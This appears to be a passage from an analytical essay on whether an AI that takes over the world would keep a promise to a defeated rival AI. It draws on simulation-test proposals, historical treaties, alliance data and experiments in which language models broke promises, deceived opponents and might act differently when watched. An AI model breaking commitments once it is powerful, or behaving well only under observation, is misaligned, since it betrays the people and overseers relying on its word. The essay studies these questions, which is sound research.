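Matolcsi was answering Soares, who had argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that people misunderstand the decision theories he helped to develop. Agents that follow these theories cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want, not out of friendliness toward similar agents. Somebody therefore has to offer them something they value more than what they give up.

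Some of Soares's criticisms concern weaker plans, and Matolcsi accepts them. Humans with present technology couldn't fool a superintelligence with a simulation. Nobody can get an AI to give up half the universe by offering it less than half in return. The loser also can't take the resources for the tests from the share it hopes to receive. DeepCent-2 couldn't persuade Safer-4 to hand over 20 units by promising to use some of them to reward Safer-4, because Safer-4 could keep all 20.

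Matolcsi avoids these problems by asking for only one planet and offering resources from worlds where humans won in return. This doesn't help DeepCent-2 much, because it is owed a fifth of everything. At Matolcsi's rate of ten planets for one, a tester would owe 200 units to Safer-4 for giving up 20, which is twice what the two AIs were dividing. Tests of this kind therefore give far more protection to a loser that was promised one planet than to a rival that was strong enough to bargain for a large share.

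Soares also thinks an AI can tell when it has reached the real world, because it will find far more computing power there than in any simulation, and a convincing explanation of how it came to exist. Matolcsi replies that a civilization spread across galaxies could build very good simulations, or even use real planets surrounded by a false sky. The tests only have to fool an AI that can take over a world but hasn't yet become much smarter, which is why Matolcsi requires the AI to bind itself early. As it expands, it will become more confident that its universe is real, since nobody would bother to simulate so much, but by then it can no longer undo its commitment.

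By the time Safer-4 and its successors have settled many star systems, they may think the probability that they are being tested is far below 20%. DeepCent-2 should therefore want Safer-4 to bind itself to the promise as soon as it wins, or sooner, while the victory could still plausibly be a test.

Soares is skeptical about threats as well. He expects a capable AI to ignore them, just as functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer. A tester that threatened to ruin promise-breakers might therefore have no effect on such an AI. Matolcsi tries to offer rewards instead. Every AI in the simulations, including those that fail the test, should end up glad that it was created.

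Soares and several other readers think the simulations are unnecessary. An updateless AI would respond to how much it was offered, however many copies of it someone was running. Matolcsi largely agrees but expects that the first AI to take over might reason more like a causal decision theorist, as he thinks many people do. For such an AI, a high chance of being in a simulation could be decisive. He also admits that some AIs might refuse to give up a planet they can see for a reward from unseen simulators.

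### What a tester would want

Safer-4 can respond sensibly to a test only if it has some idea of what the tester rewards. Soares asks why simulators should reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals effectively, or for filling space with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of a civilization like ours have a better reason than anyone else to simulate this moment in history, and that an AI trained to predict what humans approve of could make a good guess at what those descendants want.

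His answer works less well for a promise between two AIs. Human descendants might test whether Safer-4 keeps its word to a defeated rival, but they might also test whether it obeys its overseers, or whether it would give away a fifth of space to an AI that wants only power. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a tester that takes everything from AIs that keep such promises. For Safer-4 to do better by keeping its promise, the probability of a tester that punishes promise-breakers must then be above 28%, rather than the 20% that applies without the first kind of tester. If both kinds are equally likely, breaking the promise is always better, however likely Safer-4 thinks a test is.

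A related worry is that the surviving humans won't know what to offer. Soares points out that misaligned AIs might want paperclips, gold obelisks or countless other things, and that the humans may never learn which AI killed their counterparts. Matolcsi answers that they could simulate the creation of many AIs and give each one some of what it wants. Every AI would then know that its goals are about as common among the AIs that are rewarded as among those that win. Soares conceded this point after the two had tried to settle it with a bet.

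Even if DeepCent-2 would reward the right AI, others might offer more. Soares expects competition from AIs in other worlds, each of which might offer Safer-4 something in return for using the same 20 units differently, such as to make paperclips or staples. Safer-4 can give each unit away only once. If it set aside 20 units for distant trading partners and ten of them had equally good claims, DeepCent-2 would get two units, provided it was one of the ten.

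The Winner could also make counteroffers to itself. One commenter on Matolcsi's post imagines an AI that takes over and then runs its own simulations, in which it rewards young AIs that ignore the losers. Since it controls almost everything, it can run far more simulations than the losing side. Matolcsi replies that the simulations take few resources and the rewards take many, so what matters is which side will give up more. People who badly want to save one planet may offer more than an AI that values every planet equally.

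The same commenter doubts that simulations can improve on ordinary bargaining. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, they may agree that Bob gets a small slice, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. Running simulations in the worlds where Bob wins doesn't make the slice bigger, because he already got it in exchange for his resources in those worlds. By this reasoning, humans with a tiny chance of defeating an AI would get very little from it. DeepCent-2, with a 20% chance, could hope for something close to the 20 units it was promised, as long as the AIs value insurance enough to trade.

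Matolcsi's scheme also depends on winners keeping their word. He wants to commit himself now to giving up ten planets for the simulations, because he suspects that after a million years of safety his future self will find that too much. Dai doesn't think such a commitment would bind anyone. He compares it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever becomes rich, which he says the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks the adult might well honor the vow if it cost him only one part in a hundred million of his fortune.

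Another commenter suggests that a young AI, unable to tell whether the future humans would keep their side of the deal, might put the chance at 50% and still accept. For a promise of one planet in return for ten, that doubt would raise the probability of a test needed to make keeping the promise worthwhile from about 9% to 17%. For DeepCent-2's 20 units, with a tester that had promised Safer-4 its full 80, the required probability would rise from 20% to 33%.

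## History: strong states and their treaties with weaker ones

States have often had to decide whether to keep a promise to someone who could no longer hurt them. Their choices are evidence about people, not AIs, but they were real decisions, sometimes with whole countries at stake. Political scientists have mostly studied the problem from the weaker side, asking why a state would start a war instead of trusting a rival that is about to outgrow it.

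### Why the declining side fights

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One of his explanations is the commitment problem. A rising state would promise to be moderate later, but its neighbor expects it to demand more once it is strong, and may attack immediately.

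In Fearon's model, both sides know exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. The declining state fights because it fears the peacetime terms its rival will later be able to dictate, not because it expects to be attacked. Likewise, a Winner might never break its treaty with DeepCent-2. It could offer a new one that gave DeepCent-2 a single unit, and DeepCent-2 would sign because it would otherwise get nothing.

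Fearon finds some of this reasoning in the origins of the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise wasn't worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon is careful about both cases, because other causes were also at work. The cases are evidence that weaker parties expect stronger ones to exploit them. We can't tell from them whether Russia or Stalin would have kept a promise, since the wars came first.

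Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. Two states share benefits that arrive afresh every year. A war destroys a fraction d of them for good, and the victor gets the rest. Let Δ be the coming rise in one side's chance of victory. If both sides are patient enough, the declining side fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side of the formula is what the declining side loses by waiting, and the right side is what peace saves. In the running example d is 0.2, so Δ has to be more than 0.25. If DeepCent-2 disarms, Safer-4's chance of victory rises from 80% to 100%, so Δ is only 0.2. DeepCent-2 could therefore safely disarm if a war Safer-4 was certain to win would still destroy 20 units a year, because Safer-4 would get 80 units from that war and already gets 80 from the deal.

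But a true Winner can take the last 20 units without destroying anything, so it can't credibly promise to leave DeepCent-2 any of them. It can offer at most all 100 units in the first year, before its power has grown. War would give DeepCent-2 an expected 16 units every year, so it would choose war over that single payment if its discount factor was above 0.84. Human conquerors nearly always had to spend soldiers and money to finish a conquest, which gave them a reason to settle that Safer-4 would lack.

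The losses a conquest would bring protect DeepCent-2 only if it would actually resist. In Fearon's model, the stronger side makes the demands, and a state that would gain nothing from fighting gives in to all of them. Fearon points out that if the declining state could commit itself to fight later, its bargaining position wouldn't collapse and it would have no need to fight now. Small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose so that others will think them hard to subdue. DeepCent-2 would need to have some weapons left to do the same.

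Fearon also suggests a remedy, in which the rising side gives away or limits the sources of its new strength. He sees the old European custom of "compensation" as an example. A power that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. The chip replacement in *AI 2027* has a similar purpose, though both sides hand their strength to an enforcer instead of to each other.

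### Treaties with American Indian nations

The United States signed almost 600 treaties with American Indian nations between the 1780s and the early twentieth century, while its power grew enormously. The political scientist Arthur Spirling digitized them for *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). He used software to measure how similar each treaty's wording was to that of the others. He then used some well-known examples to help place all the treaties on a scale from mild to harsh, according to how much land and other resources the tribes had to give up.

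Spirling found that the terms were little affected in 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to negotiate with the tribes, although historians had pointed to that year as a possible turning point. In a later summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), he puts the crucial period about fifty years earlier, in the 1820s, when treaties became harsher because the United States had gained power relative to the tribes and could drive harder bargains. Plains Humanities, a reference site at the University of Nebraska, gives a similar account. At first the colonizing powers made treaties because they couldn't defeat the Indians. After 1812 treaties became a way of acquiring land, and in many cases officials obtained consent only by fraud and duress.

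Spirling's scale measures what the tribes signed, not how often the United States kept its side. It does support Fearon's point that a stronger party can get what it wants through new agreements. According to American Indian magazine's *1871*, when Congress stopped making treaties in 1871, it agreed to honor the roughly 368 it had already ratified. Six years later, the Lakotas surrendered the Black Hills, which an 1868 treaty had set aside for them. Plains Humanities lists that surrender among its examples of manipulation. DeepCent-2 should therefore want a bargain that it cannot sign away, even under heavy pressure from Safer-4.

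The finding about 1871 is also relevant to who controls Safer-4. Moving the decision from the president to Congress did little for the tribes, perhaps because the people who elected both wanted land. If the Oversight Committee handed its power over Safer-4 to Congress, Congress would have the same 20 units to gain, and DeepCent-2 would be no better able to resist.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the broken treaties as their main historical example of a last round. They suggest that concern for reputation didn't prevent the betrayals because the European powers were already known as less than trustworthy in diplomacy. Their leaders may also have felt nothing about cheating foreigners of another race who could no longer threaten them.

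A footnote adds that in some other cases a European faction "mostly kept the deal", and that some of those tribes still exist. Yudkowsky and Soares don't name the tribes or explain why they fared better. If the Europeans kept their word because they valued it, then people sometimes behave well in a last round. But if nobody happened to want the land, the example gives DeepCent-2 little reason to expect the same treatment, because Safer-4 has a use for every star.

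Their other example is the British East India Company, which in the eighteenth century often began its operations in a region of India by making deals with local factions. In Bengal it offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded the army, become Nawab, the ruler of the province. He became Nawab, but before long the Company was the real ruler. On a narrow reading the Company kept its promise, since it had offered him a throne and not the power that usually went with one. Safer-4 could similarly hand over a fifth of space and then control whatever DeepCent-2 did there. The bargain also caused the shift in power, because Mir Jafar's plan to take the throne gave the Company its way in. DeepCent-2 likewise weakens itself when it disarms.

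### How often allies keep their word

States in military alliances promise to help each other in war. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) reports that when war came, states fulfilled these commitments about 75% of the time.

Leeds then studied the other 25%. Major powers were more likely than minor ones to break an alliance. States were also more likely to break one if their power or system of government had changed substantially since they signed it. One explanation is that states rarely sign alliances they expect to break, so they tend to break them when something has changed the value of the deal. Between 2028 and 2040, Safer-4's power would change far more than any state's ever has.

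Later estimates are lower. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to cover 1816 to 2003 and found that states honored 50% of their commitments. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), Chiba, Johnson and Leeds put the figure at about two-thirds over two centuries. The estimates differ partly because researchers define alliances and fulfillment differently. Chiba and colleagues also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members, though a few closely related cases account for much of that drop. One study concluded that the United States had fulfilled none of its commitments since 1945, but a 2023 report from FFI, Norway's defense research institute, argues that the method is poorly suited to the American case.

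DeepCent-2 has to be 80% sure of receiving its 20 units, and all these rates are lower. The table shows how much Safer-4 would have to promise if DeepCent-2 thought it was exactly as reliable as the average ally.

| Estimate | Commitments fulfilled | Units Safer-4 would have to promise |
|---|---|---|
| *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* | 75% | 21.3 |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 67% | 24 |
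| *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* | 50% | 32 |

Safer-4 would still prefer each of these promises to war, since it would give up as many as 36 units to avoid one. On this evidence, the two AIs could reach a deal even if Safer-4 were no more honest than a typical government.

But the comparison is rough. Allies usually still need each other, and an ally that breaks its word will have to deal with the same governments again, so one might expect a Winner to keep its word less often. But fulfilling an alliance means sending people to die in an ally's war, while Safer-4 only has to leave some stars alone. The sample probably also makes alliances look less reliable than they are. Chiba and colleagues note that doubts about an alliance can encourage rivals to attack. If so, wars test doubtful alliances more often, and solid ones may never appear in the data because rivals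 don't dare to challenge them.

### Winners who bound themselves

Some victors have deliberately limited their own power. Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines what the leading states did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. A state that has just won can dominate the others, leave them to their disputes, or try to build a lasting order that they will accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them, so it joins institutions whose rules restrict it as well.

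The victor gives up some of what it could take now. In return, it gets cooperation it doesn't have to compel and rules that may still favor it after its power declines. In a review of Ikenberry's book, Roland (2003) describes the United States after 1945 as trading its dominance for arrangements that secured peace and an open world economy. Ikenberry thinks an order is stable when states gain little extra from being powerful and a lot from belonging to its institutions.

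This kind of restraint would appeal to Safer-4 only if it had similar things to gain. Suppose it expects to lose everything if its dominance ends, unless strong institutions protect its 80 units. It should then accept the limits if it thinks it is more than 20% likely to lose its dominance. The United States could reasonably worry about decline because earlier great powers had declined. An AI that controls all the computing power within reach might think its own decline much less likely. The United States also wanted Western Europe and Japan as willing trading partners and as allies against the Soviet Union, while such an AI would have less use for DeepCent-2's cooperation.

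Spirling and Ikenberry seem to disagree about whether institutions can protect the weak because they studied different kinds of institutions. The reform of 1871 only changed which Americans negotiated, and gave the tribes no new way to hold the government to its word. The institutions built after 1945 included many states that could refuse to cooperate. For DeepCent-2, a change in how the Oversight Committee votes would resemble the reform of 1871. A treaty AI that DeepCent-2 helped to design would be closer to the institutions Ikenberry studied, and stronger, since Consensus-1 can use force.

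Ikenberry also argues that the settlements became more binding as democracy spread. One reason is that outsiders can observe and lobby a democracy as it makes decisions, so they have less to fear from a sudden change of policy. An AI that let its rival inspect its reasoning would offer some of the same reassurance.

It is less certain whether the restraint lasts. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, revisited his argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China. More recently, The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* finds that doubts about American reliability have grown markedly under President Trump, who has talked of annexing Greenland, but that America's core allies have not responded simply by hedging. A winner's restraint can therefore last for decades and still leave its partners unsure whether it will continue, and DeepCent-2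 would need it to last for as long as there are stars to divide.

### How an AI winner would differ

No human winner has ever been all-powerful. Even a defeated people could make an occupation expensive, and every victor knew that it might someday be weak again. An AI winner that faced neither danger would be less likely to keep its word than the states in these studies, and having no other rivals would make it less likely still. After 1945 the United States was competing with the Soviet Union, so it had to consider how its treatment of one country would look to others. A Safer-4 that had outgrown every competitor would not have that concern.

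Domestic politics pushed human winners both to keep treaties and to break them. Critics at home could embarrass a government that broke its promises. An AI whose copies all share its goals may have no such critics, which makes betrayal easier. But much of the pressure to break treaties came from home too. In the 1780s American soldiers evicted settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to the tribes, and more settlers kept arriving. An AI that controlled all its own ships could keep everybody out of DeepCent-2's territory if it wanted to. In this respect, it is more likely than the early United States to do what it intends, whether that is keeping a promise or breaking it.

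Governments also change, and new leaders may care little about what their predecessors wanted from a treaty, which fits Leeds's finding about changes in systems of government. If an AI has stable goals, the same AI that made a promise could still be keeping it thousands of years later, so it is more likely than a state to be faithful. This advantage disappears if humans can give Safer-4 new orders, or if growing into Safer-∞ changes its values. That change could be greater than any caused by an election or revolution.

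Finally, human winners shared a psychology with the people they dealt with. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that many rulers generously rewarded even foreign supporters, and attribute this to a sense of honor that varies widely between people. An AI without anything like it is less likely to keep its word once breaking it serves its interests. But honor did little for the tribes whose land the Europeans wanted, because people so often felt bound by it only toward their own group. If OpenBrain managed to train Safer-4 to keep promises to everyone, DeepCent-2 might be safer with it than most defeated nations have been with their conquerors.

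## Experiments with people and language models

A government that breaks a treaty has to consider how its own public, its other allies and whoever might defeat it one day will react. Experimenters can remove these concerns by having strangers make promises to each other in games with real money at stake, and making sure that nobody finds out who cheated. They can then count how many people keep their word anyway. More recently, researchers have run similar games with language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

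### People who could cheat unseen

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each pair, player A could refuse to deal, in which case both got $5, or could trust player B. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or choose "Roll", which paid B $10 and gave A $12 unless a die came up one. Choosing "Roll" therefore gave A $10 on average. If A got nothing, the experimenters never told A whether B had taken the $14 or the die had come up one.

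The payoffs have the same shape as those in the running example.

| Outcome | Player B | Player A | Safer-4 | DeepCent-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $5 | $5 | 64 | 16 |
| Promise kept | $10 | $10 on average | 80 | 20 |
| Promise broken | $14 | $0 | 100 | 0 |

Even when nobody could send messages, 44% of the Bs chose Roll, although there would be no deals if everyone were selfish and knew it. When each B could write A a note first, 67% of the Bs chose Roll, and more As trusted them. In a second version, where refusing to deal paid each player $7, notes raised the share of Bs who chose Roll from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who had promised to choose Roll did so, compared with 33% of those who had made no promise.

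Honest people may be more willing to make promises. That would explain some of the gap between 79% and 33%, but not why notes made honesty more common overall. Notes from A to B had no such effect. Some Bs might have kept their promises only because the experimenters could see what they did. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this by repeating the experiment with a double-blind procedure, which hides each person's choice even from the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results.

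Most of these people gave up $4 to keep a promise when nobody could catch them. If DeepCent-2 thought Safer-4 was as reliable as they were, Safer-4 would have to promise only slightly more than 20 units to get a deal. But the Bs had little to gain by cheating and chose before learning whether A had trusted them, whereas Safer-4 will have a fifth of space to gain and will know that DeepCent-2 has disarmed.

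### Keeping one's word or avoiding guilt

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by "guilt aversion". On this theory, people dislike letting others down, so how guilty B feels about cheating depends on how much B thinks A was expecting. Let b be the probability of Roll that B thinks A has in mind, and let g be how many dollars B would give up to avoid disappointing A by one dollar. If B cheats, A loses the $10 × b that A was counting on, so B chooses Roll when

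14 − 10gb < 10.

If g is 0.5, B chooses Roll only when b is above 0.8. In this theory, a promise works because it makes A more hopeful and B knows this. The players' guesses about each other fit the theory. In every version of the experiment, Bs who chose Roll made higher guesses about what the As expected of them than Bs who cheated did. In one version, the guesses averaged 73% among Bs who chose Roll and 45% among those who cheated.

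This would be an unreliable kind of honesty for DeepCent-2 to depend on. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that poker players don't feel guilty about bluffing, because everyone expects it. DeepCent-2 expects its 20 units only because it trusts Consensus-1. If Consensus-1 failed, DeepCent-2 would probably expect nothing, and a Winner that cared only about its rival's expectations would have little reason left to hand over the units.

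Another possible explanation for the guesses is that people who intend to be honest assume others can tell. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate a dislike of disappointing people from a preference for keeping one's word.

In his experiment, 192 German students played eight rounds, each with a new partner. In each round, a computer picked one member of the pair at random to be the "dictator". The dictator could either take 14 euros and leave the other person, the recipient, with nothing, or choose Roll, which gave the dictator 10 euros and the recipient a five-in-six chance of 12. Before the computer picked, the partners exchanged short messages by computer, and 79% of the students promised to choose Roll if they became the dictator.

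Before the dictators chose, the computer gave half of them a different recipient. These dictators knew about the switch and could read the messages their new recipient had received, but recipients didn't know whether they had been switched. A switched dictator could therefore face a recipient who expected Roll because someone else had promised it. The table shows the results for dictators who had themselves promised to choose Roll. The middle column gives their average guess at how strongly the recipient expected Roll, from 0 to 1.

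| The dictator now faces | Expectation the dictator attributes to the recipient | Dictators who chose Roll |
|---|---|---|
| The person they made the promise to | 0.80 | 73% |
| Someone who got a promise from a stranger | 0.76 | 54% |
| Someone who got no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Dictators were more generous only to the person they had made a promise to. If people kept promises only to avoid disappointing others, the first two groups of dictators should have behaved alike, and the third should have been less generous than the second. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word.

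That preference explains only part of what the dictators did. About half of them shared the money even when they had made the recipient no promise, and having made one changed roughly one decision in five. An AI without ordinary human generosity would need a much stronger attachment to its promises to be as reliable as these students.

Of the people in these experiments, Vanberg's dictators were in the position most like the Winner's. They made a promise when either player might still have ended up in charge, and then gained complete power over the other player. Most kept their word. But their power lasted for a single decision about 4 euros, and they were the same people who had made the promise a few minutes before.

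The switched dictators, who gave strangers' promises almost no weight, resemble a successor that inherits somebody else's promise. Their behavior is a bad sign for DeepCent-2 if Safer-∞ comes to think of Safer-4 as a different agent, or if a later Oversight Committee thinks of the bargain as its predecessors' promise rather than its own. The comparison isn't exact, because the switched dictators had gained nothing from the promises they inherited, while Safer-∞ would own everything that Safer-4 had gained by making its promise.

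### When people can see the end coming

People behave quite differently in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma than in earlier rounds. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students in New York play 20 or 30 of these games, each with a new partner. Every game lasted four or eight rounds, and the players knew which. In each round, both players got 51 points if they both cooperated and 39 if they both defected. In an "easy" version, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 points and the cooperator got 22. In a "difficult" version, those payoffs were 87 and 5.

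To predict who would start by cooperating, Embrey and colleagues imagine a player choosing between the grim strategy and always defecting. They rescale the points so that a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 and a round of mutual defection 0. Let G be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator, L the loss from cooperating with a defector, and H the number of rounds. If the other player is also grim, being grim earns H, while defecting earns 1 + G once and nothing afterwards. If the other player always defects, being grim loses L once. A player should therefore start by cooperating if the probability that the other is grim is greater than

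L / (H − 1 + L − G).

The table compares this threshold with how people played in the second half of the experiment, when they had plenty of practice.

| Game | Confidence needed to start cooperating | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

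The incentives greatly affected how people played at the start but had almost no effect on how they played at the end. In the long, easy game, most players learned to cooperate as long as their partner did, then defect once they reached a round they had in mind. With practice they chose an earlier round, as backward induction predicts. But the change was slow, and when Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer experiments, a good deal of cooperation remained.

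Few people cooperated at the end of these games, whereas most of Vanberg's dictators kept their promises. One reason may be that nobody in these games had promised anything. Another is that both players chose at once, so some may have defected because they expected their partner to. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments that tried to separate the effect of this expectation from the effect of having no rounds left. Both found that people had been cooperating mainly for strategic reasons.

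A Winner has nothing to fear from its rival, which has already taken its risk. In that respect, Safer-4 is more like a dictator than a player in the eighth round. If Safer-4 were human, DeepCent-2 could take some reassurance from an explicit promise but very little from years of good behavior.

### Models with a shrinking future

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which language models played against one another and against simple programs such as tit for tat. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and wrote a reason for each. Every game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, rather than a fixed last round. The researchers told the models this chance and instructed them to get as many points as possible.

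Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator got 5. By the formula for repeated games, cooperation can be worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 50%. The chance was well above 50% in the first two conditions and well below it in the third. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

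| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In the longest games, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini cooperated at nearly the same rate. When few further rounds were likely, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than ever. DeepCent-2 would likewise have difficulty telling from Safer-4's cooperation before its victory whether it would keep its promise afterward.

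After each stage of the tournaments, strategies that had scored well became more common and those that had scored badly died out. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, GPT-4o-mini disappeared by the third stage, and copies of Gemini eventually made up 16 of the 24 players. If AI developers, or AIs themselves, chose successors by their results in games like these, they would select for models that defect when it is safe to do so.

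Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The models are small and now old, and none of them could make a promise or become more powerful than its opponent. The experiment is evidence that some models respond to the end of a relationship in line with game theory and others don't, but we can't infer from it how a more advanced AI would respond.

### Promises that models didn't choose

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested promises directly by having nine models play six well-known single-round games. Each model read the rules, what it had "publicly announced" it would do, and what the other players had announced, then privately chose what to do. The other players existed only in the description. Each model faced at least 750 situations, five times each, and the researchers used its most common answer to each situation.

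On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of the situations. If DeepCent-2 applied this rate to Safer-4 and expected it to keep only 43% of its promises, Safer-4 would have to offer DeepCent-2 about 37 units, but it would rather fight than give up more than 36.

But the average includes many foolish promises. In one game, for example, the group's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, so a player who has promised more effort than everyone else can do less without hurting anybody. Models broke their promises about 73% of the time when they could gain by doing so without harming the group, and about 38% of the time when their gain harmed the group.

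The public-goods game is a better guide to the Winner's choice, because anyone who gains by breaking a promise in it hurts the others. Each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and all the players divide it equally. With five players, each token returns only 0.3 tokens to its contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

| Model | Promises broken, all games | Promises broken, public-goods game with five players |
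|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% |

A player could have promised anything from zero to five tokens, so one who always contributed nothing would break five promises out of six, or 83%. Four of the nine models broke their promises at that rate or within a percentage point of it. They seem to have chosen the most profitable move regardless of what they had promised.

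The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations for 20,428 broken promises and score how aware the models seemed of breaking them. For most models, GPT-5.1 found little or no awareness in the majority of explanations. Many explanations didn't mention the announcement. The explanations were short, so the models may have noticed more than they wrote.

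Even so, the finding suggests a problem for anyone inspecting Safer-4. DeepCent-2 might search Safer-4's thoughts for a plan to betray the bargain and find none, because Safer-4 hadn't made one. When the time came, Safer-4 would work out the best use for 100 units without considering the promise.

The experiment's main weakness is that the models hadn't made the promises themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned them so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one of its own. Vanberg's results are a reason to doubt this, because his dictators kept most of their own promises and ignored other people's. A model that reads that it has announced something may be closer to a switched dictator than to someone who made a promise.

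### Crises with a deadline

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances and then write their moves in secret, so they can promise one thing and do another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports that earlier studies of language models playing Diplomacy found both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive. His own experiment also let models say one thing and do another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose its action from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

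Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's actions matched its words 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne thinks Claude was deliberately building trust while little was at stake. Whether or not it was, anyone who judged Claude by its early turns would have been badly wrong about the later ones.

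In 12 of the games, the models knew the game would end on a set turn. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all the games with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so their storylines may explain some of the difference.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. Gemini noticed the pattern and, on the final turn, predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 announced a large nuclear campaign and chose one, which a random accident in the simulation then turned into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats had misled Gemini, even though its last announcement was true. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation, though a single game can't show whether it had planned to.

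These announcements also differ from the promise to DeepCent-2. A leader who hides a plan from an enemy hasn't broken a bargain, because the enemy gave nothing in return for the announcement. GPT-5.2 escalated when it was about to lose, not after it had won. The game ended when one side won, so no model had to decide what to do with a defeated rival.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments with language models tests the condition that defines a Winner. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments and the games that Shi and colleagues used, the players had equal power throughout. In Payne's crises the balance shifted, but the weaker side could usually still fight. Tests in which models read each other's code don't make up for this, since a model can understand what a program will do without caring about its own commitments.

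A closer experiment would let two models negotiate their own bargain. After one had given up something valuable and the other had become too strong to punish, the stronger model would choose whether to keep its promise. The researchers could borrow Vanberg's switch and have some of the winners inherit a promise that a different model had made. They could also vary how well the weaker model could inspect the stronger one before the deal. If winners kept their promises more often when their rivals had been able to inspect them well, this would suggest that the winners reason somewhat like updateless agents. If inspection made no difference, it would be more likely that they value the promise itself.

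Even this experiment would be flawed if the researchers told the model what goal to pursue, as they do in most existing experiments. Shi and colleagues instruct it to maximize its final payout, and Payne and Alloui-Cros tell it to maximize its score. A model that breaks a promise under those instructions may be obeying its user. The results therefore show how a model weighs a promise against an instruction to win, but not what it would do without that instruction. How a model weighs the two may matter more for Safer-4, because the Oversight Committee could instruct it to win.

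Models may also recognize that they are being tested. The prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game appear in many textbooks, so a model may simply repeat an answer it has memorized. Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make memorized answers less useful by randomizing how long games lasted and by having models play each other. But a model could still realize that no real money or territory was at stake. It might then play more ruthlessly than it would if the stakes were real, or behave unusually well because it suspected that its developers were watching. A Safer-4 that had kept its promises in every test because it suspected it was being watched might stop once it was sure that its victory was real.

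### Whether trained honesty would last

Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which people keep promises, break them and argue about whether they should have. When GPT-4o-mini cooperated 96% of the time in games that were almost certain to end, it may have been imitating considerate people without caring about cooperation itself. Imitation would be enough for DeepCent-2 if the habit survived as its rival became far more capable, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not.

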